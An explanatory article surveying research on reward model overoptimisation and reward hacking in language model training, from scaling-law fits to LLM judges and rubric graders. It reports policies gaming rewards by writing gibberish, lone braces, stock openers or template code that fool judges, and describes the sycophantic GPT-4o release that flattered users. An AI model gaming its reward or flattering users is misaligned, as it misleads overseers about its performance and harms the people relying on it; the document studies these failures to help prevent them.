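Unlike video games, chatbot answers have no score that can serve as the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from up to 90,000 of its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Many later studies of overoptimisation use the same design.

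### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This changes which answers come out without changing the model, and its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward R:

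Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting model at 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n gives R = d − 0.1d². The slope is 1 − 0.2d, so the gold reward peaks at d = 5, where it is 2.5, and returns to 0 at d = 10. Doubling β halves both the distance to the peak and its height:

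| Answers sampled | d | Gold reward if β = 0.1 | Gold reward if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

The peak comes at about 1,400 answers with the worse proxy, but reaching it with the better one would take more answers than anyone could feasibly sample. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions then held on a run of 60,000.

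In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1, the peak is at d = 2.7 if β is 0.5 and at d = 4.5 if β is 0.4, so a modest improvement in the proxy allows much more optimisation before that peak. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

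Some methods train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the proxies grew while β fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked higher and after more optimisation.

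Training proxies on more data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more, since their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that a more capable policy might actively manipulate its reward model, which could change this result.

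Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how the achievable reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, by treating optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log n, and comparisons give information only about the answers they cover. The largest possible gain in this model is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of either log M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. If the gain followed √(log M) exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Under the model, a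 developer with ten times as many comparisons should allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train any policies.

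### What a gold model can't measure

The gold reward in these experiments is also learned. Gao and colleagues note that their design doesn't capture any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people really want, and that the errors of the gold and proxy models may be correlated. If both models overrate long answers, for example, a policy that pads its answers gets a higher gold score, which counts as an improvement. Real quality may therefore peak earlier in optimisation than the gold score does.

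These experiments also lack a control group trained on a specified reward, as does the later work on the accuracy of preference models and on ways to protect them. This research can therefore show that optimisation exploits preference models, but not that it exploits them more than it would exploit a specified reward.

### Length, formatting and agreement

Preference data often favour longer answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. However, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

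Formatting can have a similar effect. RewardBench, a widely used test, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. In its mathematics questions, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy must have come from the format rather than the mathematics.

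On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. This version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

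OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

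A more accurate model of users' ratings would not have fixed this, because the ratings themselves favoured agreement. The same bias affected one of the checks before release, in which OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward signal.

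### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

*reWordBench* tests reward models on altered versions of RewardBench questions and answers. Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better. These ranged from ordinary paraphrases and typos to deliberately misleading changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of wrong code. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance.

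They also trained three reward models of their own. One was standard, one had paraphrased answers added to its training data, and one had an extra penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The penalty worked better than the added data, and the table compares it with standard training:

| Type of question | Standard model, original questions | Standard model, altered questions | Standard model's drop from paraphrasing alone | Model with penalty, altered questions |
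|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 69.1% |

Except on safety questions, paraphrasing did much less damage than the average change, so the overall drops exaggerate the effect of ordinary rewording. The penalty helped with changes that the model had never trained on, but slightly reduced accuracy on the original questions. Wu and colleagues also used the standard model and the model with the penalty to select answers, then trained policies on each model's selections. A language model judge preferred the policies trained on the penalised model's selections in up to 59% of cases.

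Reward models also score lower on new questions, though the test's format alone could explain most of the drop. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. The new test is harder by design because most questions require picking one correct answer out of four instead of two. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do so only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

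One part of the test checks whether reward models can identify answers that follow an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Malik and colleagues used short programs to identify the correct answers. The best of the leading reward models they list scored 66%, compared with 25% for guessing. For instructions like these, a written rule is a more accurate reward than a learned reward model.

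Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal errors that appear only when something searches for them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They counted an attack as successful if the first reward model scored the answer above an alternative that human judges thought was better. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy on each reward model for three times the length of training that gave the best results.

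| Reward model | Success of trained attacker | Success of ordinary overtrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 340B model to answers without punctuation, and the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle. All three models had serious errors, but a deliberate search found far more of them than ordinary training did. The 70B model was also the gold model in the paper's simulated experiments, so a gold reward can have exploitable errors too.

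### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

A reward model's accuracy is a much better guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, and the models' scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, the weakest produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because they were based on a different language model from the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

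*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models match individual users' preferences, found weaker correlations. Scores on the best of the three benchmarks it compared had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results.

One reason is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate. But the push towards the good answer depends on its margin over the average reward, which is 0.01 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, so the second pushes 40 times as hard. Rescaling the scores won't help if the first model uses most of its range on answers the policy rarely gives.

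Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow whenever a reward has low variance across the policy's likely answers, however accurate the reward is. In their tests on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, one reward ranked all answers exactly as the gold reward did but gave them similar scores. Policies trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate rewards, the best of which ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

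After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison included only a few rewards, one of them deliberately unusual. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

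Razin and colleagues also trained a policy on the gold reward itself. For the first few passes, it improved more slowly than policies trained on some of the proxies, much as learned rewards sometimes worked better than the true reward on Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks. With more training, the policies trained on those proxies stopped improving or got worse, and they lost their advantage. A short experiment could therefore make a learned reward look better than the reward it imitates. The gold reward here was also a learned model, so the experiment doesn't compare learned rewards with specified ones.

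### How well do the defences work?

Averaging several reward models, as McKinney and colleagues did in their grid task, can dilute one model's mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes two kinds of ensemble that are more conservative. If three models score an answer 1, 1 and 7, the average is 3. The first kind uses the lowest score, 1. The second subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance is 8 in this example, so a weight of 0.25 also gives 1. Using the lowest score prevents overrating as long as at least one model scores the answer correctly.

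The reward models in an ensemble often share mistakes, though. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. Ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even then all members share some errors, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes.

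The measured benefit of averaging reward models can be small. In experiments with repeated feedback, Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds. The average did no better overall than the latest reward model, and worse than a single reward model trained on all the comparisons. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the average nearly caught up by the fourth round.

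Bukharin and colleagues found a possible reason for the limited benefit. They measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with the gold score, and found almost no correlation on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one on answers from their attacker (−0.70). Disagreement therefore helps identify very strange answers, but penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise.

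Bukharin and colleagues trained the reward model adversarially by adding about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the preference data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary answer. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in standard RLHF. In the simulated experiments, however, the best gold score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delaying collapse. The method also tripled computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard accuracy test would have missed most of the improvement.

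*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the starting model, and that a language model judge preferred their answers. Increasing the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high made no significant difference to the judge's preferences. Using more than about 1,000 attack answers made policies worse, possibly because the answers were too similar.

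Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new proxy for each round, its final gold reward should be βd log k higher than with one round. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, going from one round to two adds 1.25, while going from three to four adds only 0.52. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

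The slowdown that Wolf and colleagues saw after about three rounds broadly fits this pattern. It isn't a strict test, because their best method restarted the policy each round, so the distances did not accumulate.

New labels also help only if they don't share the bias that needs fixing. More ratings from ChatGPT users, for example, would probably have kept rewarding agreement.

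## Does a language model exploit a learned judge more than a written rule?

Either a program or a trained judge can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, which allows a controlled comparison that research on preference models lacks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on the same problems several times and changed only the verifier. Adding a judge to a written rule improved the results in some runs, but in others the model learned to get rewards by writing gibberish.

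### Rules that reject right answers

Huang and colleagues first tested verifiers on a fixed set of answers, which GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Three widely used rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more. The simplest one, which mostly compares text, had an average recall of 86%. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, reached 92–93%.

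One typical false negative was an answer of 45° when the reference answer was π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, recall was only 35–58%.

Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the cost of such errors. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of being right is

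J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In one cited comparison, a rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J (1 minus the two error rates) was about 0.90. A language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J was about 0.50. If the errors are random, a lower J mostly slows learning. But if the policy can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts, ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises during training. Once the judge accepts every wrong answer the policy gives, J is zero or negative.

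### One judge helped and a more accurate one failed

In the training runs, the judge graded only the answers that the rule had rejected. This kept the rule's reliable acceptances and let the judge accept correct answers in unusual formats. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, trained without a KL penalty.

The first judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training as a judge. It raised the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 with the rule alone to 57.3, and increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from another small judge used in the same way.

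Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same judge on about 20,000 of its own outputs whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rule had rejected, tuning raised the judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. About 17% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 of them, the original judge would therefore accept roughly 83 right answers and 39 wrong ones. The tuned judge would accept more right answers, roughly 105, with no increase in wrong ones.

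The tuned judge failed in training after about 450 iterations, when the training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward, which came from GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of meaningless text.

The training algorithm helps explain why such a trick spreads. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge wrongly accepts one that is just a brace. If three other answers are right, all four score 1.0. If no other answer is right, the brace scores 2.6. The same brace may also work on thousands of questions, while a right answer usually works on only one.

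Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second set of mathematics problems and a set of science questions. They also tried general-verifier, a judge that other researchers had trained:

| Verifier | First maths set | Second maths set | Science set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule and untuned judge | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
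| Rule and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule and tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The policy exploited the tuned judge on all three sets. These scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, so the 55.6 doesn't reflect the later collapse. The policy trained with general-verifier, which was also trained on labelled verdicts, showed no sign of hacking and beat the policy trained with the rule every time. Fine-tuning a judge therefore doesn't always make it exploitable in practice.

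### Which judges resisted?

xVerify, a discriminative judge, gives only a verdict, whereas the tuned judge writes out its reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues combined a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify with the rule, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout training. The final policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained on the rule alone.

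They also attacked the judges directly, using 471 problems and 13 kinds of fake answer. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three kinds, and whether the policy had found an exploit in training:

| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned judge | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | No |
| Tuned judge | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | Yes |
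| general-verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | No |
| xVerify 3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | No |

xVerify did well on both tests, but for the other judges the attacks were a poor guide to training. Tuning halved the judge's weakness to gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the exploits the policy found. The untuned judge accepted empty symbols almost a quarter of the time and got through training unharmed. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find that judge's flaws. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy found similar flaws in the tuned judge.

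Luck probably matters too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy was trained against the same kind of judge with ten random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe, although xVerify's resistance to direct attacks makes its clean run more convincing.

### Strong judges that accept a colon

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was a much larger model and had the reference answer to every question. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and became stock openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi report that "Thought process:" eventually made up 94% of outputs.

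Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and several openers, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. They also measured the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test made of ordinary answers:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
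| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Master-RM 7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The first six judges are within 1.6 points of one another in accuracy, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses hundreds of times as often as Master-RM. A test of ordinary answers can't reveal this weakness because almost none of them consist of only a colon. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 or 72 billion.

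A judge's accuracy still matters at the low end. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than its starting model, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But Qwen2.5-72B's 94% accuracy did not prevent a collapse.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. It fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of general reasoning questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another.

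This may explain why Huang and colleagues found the same model hard to fool. Their instructions for untuned judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. Their comparison between the tuned and untuned judges is also weaker because only the tuned judge was given the question. The tuned judge's instructions may have contributed to its failure, though general-verifier and xVerify were also given the question and were still hard to fool.

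### Does reasoning make a judge easier to fool?

Huang and colleagues suggest that xVerify resists attacks partly because it doesn't write out reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. They also think that training on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a judge to ignore superficial features.

Other results favour the second explanation. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also gave a verdict without reasoning first, and some accepted most of the empty responses. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the share that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's share from 12.6% to 40.4%. Multi-sub RM, which started as Qwen2.5-7B and learned from 160,000 labelled verdicts, accepted 1.1%. Training for the task helped far more than leaving out the reasoning did.

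Gupta and Joshi describe a study of open-ended tasks that supports the same conclusion. Policies hacked judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges instead learned to write answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used to grade them.

### DeepSeek's choice of rules for R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the model's developers avoided learned rewards for reasoning problems. They had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining those models takes substantial computing power and complicates the process.

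DeepSeek therefore trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on only two rule-based rewards. One checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the other checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1 also needed to be helpful and safe in ordinary conversation, which no rule could measure. Its developers trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

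DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for 26 times as long as it trained R1 on preference rewards. This shows how much its developers thought they could optimise against each kind of reward before the model exploited it. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks differed as well as the rewards.

The developers did use a language model to judge answers to some reasoning problems. The judge compared sampled answers with reference answers, and the accepted answers became examples for supervised training. Selecting examples once gives a model far less opportunity to learn to exploit a judge's mistakes than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning do.

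### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

A process reward model grades each step, so it can give a useful signal before the policy reaches any right answers, but it can also reward steps that only look like good reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a policy with such a model and then rephrased the policy's answers. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that part of the gain came from wording rather than logic.

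In another experiment they describe, a process reward model scored whole answers during training, and accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The researchers avoided this drop by using the process reward only when every sampled answer to a question was wrong. If any answer was right, the reward came from the outcome check alone, so the learned reward only ranked wrong answers against each other.

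*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) also reports a policy exploiting the learned part of a mixed reward. The agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text. On 450 human-labeled attempts, the combined verifier had 99% precision, compared with 53% for a language model judging everything.

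When an early version of this verifier served as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex template code. The judge accepted these messages, though they contained no useful information. This happened on search tasks, where the final message is the only action to check, so the rules provided little protection.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

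A judge using a rubric makes many small decisions, and any of them can be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. They used three newer models from different companies as a reference panel.

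On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
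| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

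The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the two made similar types of mistakes. For example, a judge might credit an answer that gave only a drug's dose when the criterion asked for the dose and the main side effect. Judges also credited points that an answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

Even with the strong judge, training made the medical answers longer, less relevant and less accurate, though also more complete. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it did not. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding, so much of the remaining failure came from the written criteria rather than the judge.

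### Can developers harden a judge?

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM by adding examples of empty reasoning to a judge's training data. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then added the fragments to the 160,000 examples used for Multi-sub RM and trained the same starting model. The share of empty responses accepted fell from 1.1% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.5%.

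None of the test phrases appeared in the added examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it to see whether optimisation would find new ways to fool it.

In an experiment that included policy training, Gupta and Joshi searched for short strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers accepted during training fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight of the collapses that wrong acceptances had caused across two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs did not find them, but a stronger policy or a longer run might.

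Froger and colleagues stopped the template-code exploit in Gaia2 by adding a general check on the style of the agent's messages. They saw no further hacking in later experiments.

Developers can also watch for signs that training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so developers could not have used it to tell when to stop.

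### Qwen models and random rewards

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used one. This matters because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward contains no information about the answers.

In the best-known case, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

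Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that GRPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and this limit incidentally strengthens the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third group argues that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to matter and attributes the gains to the model's strength. This group also reports gains on other model families.

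A Qwen model's improvement after training on a judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge's verdicts were useful. Comparisons between verifiers are more reliable, because any improvement that doesn't depend on the reward should appear in every run. The effect of random rewards also doesn't explain why a policy would start answering every question with a brace. Such collapses are better evidence than the gains, though it is unclear how often they would occur in other model families.

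Another possible source of error is the oracle, GPT-4o, which could miss some hacking. It agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary answers in Huang and colleagues' study, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer to 40% of grade-school arithmetic questions. GPT-4o is unlikely to have missed a collapse in the policy trained with xVerify, however, because that policy also improved on competition problems with known answers.

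Huang and colleagues also compared a rule with a rule plus a judge, not with a judge alone. Hong and colleagues' earlier experiment replaced the rule entirely with a frozen reward model, and training collapsed with the reward model but not with the rule. In both studies the rule compared final answers with a reference, so the results may not apply to other written rules, such as unit tests.

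## When do agents exploit rewards written as code?

A rule that compares a final answer with a reference leaves a policy little to exploit. Other rewards written as code measure the goal less directly, and agents have exploited many of them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek that had no penalty for leaving the play area, so the hiders learned to run away from the seekers forever. In several Atari games, agents repeated a short loop of moves that gave a small reward each time, although other ways of playing would have scored higher.

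### Flawed formulas and more capable agents

Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each reward and scored them by a true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because larger policies switched to a different strategy.

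In one traffic case, the goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. The policy controlled a car joining a motorway. Small policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged. If merging would leave ten cars travelling at 50 mph, and stopping lets the other nine travel at 60, then stopping raises the average to 54 mph, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

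Rewards that gave a term too little weight did harm less often than rewards that measured the wrong thing. Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right terms but underweighted one of them, and the true reward fell as networks grew in only one of these cases. It fell in four of the other five, where the reward left out a penalty, replaced the goal with a related quantity, or covered only part of the road. But network size is only one kind of capability. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth flying did no harm as networks grew, yet the true reward fell when training ran for longer.

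More capable agents sometimes did better on both rewards. When agents in Riverraid were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger policies flew more skilfully and also got higher game scores. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Pan and colleagues designed these rewards to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary formulas fail. They also didn't train any policies on learned rewards for comparison.

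### Random errors mostly slow learning

When a verifier returns 0 or 1, a right answer earns J more reward on average than a wrong one, where J is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones, J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.14 = 0.76.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J implies when the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. They model GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. If p is the share of wrong answers, then

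rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the learning speed and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and if it is below zero, they take over. With the verifier above, and half the answers wrong, the policy learns about 76% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

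The delay grows near the end of training. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, so doubling the time removes three quarters of the remaining errors. If it randomly rejects some right answers, the share falls as 1/t, and doubling the time removes only half.

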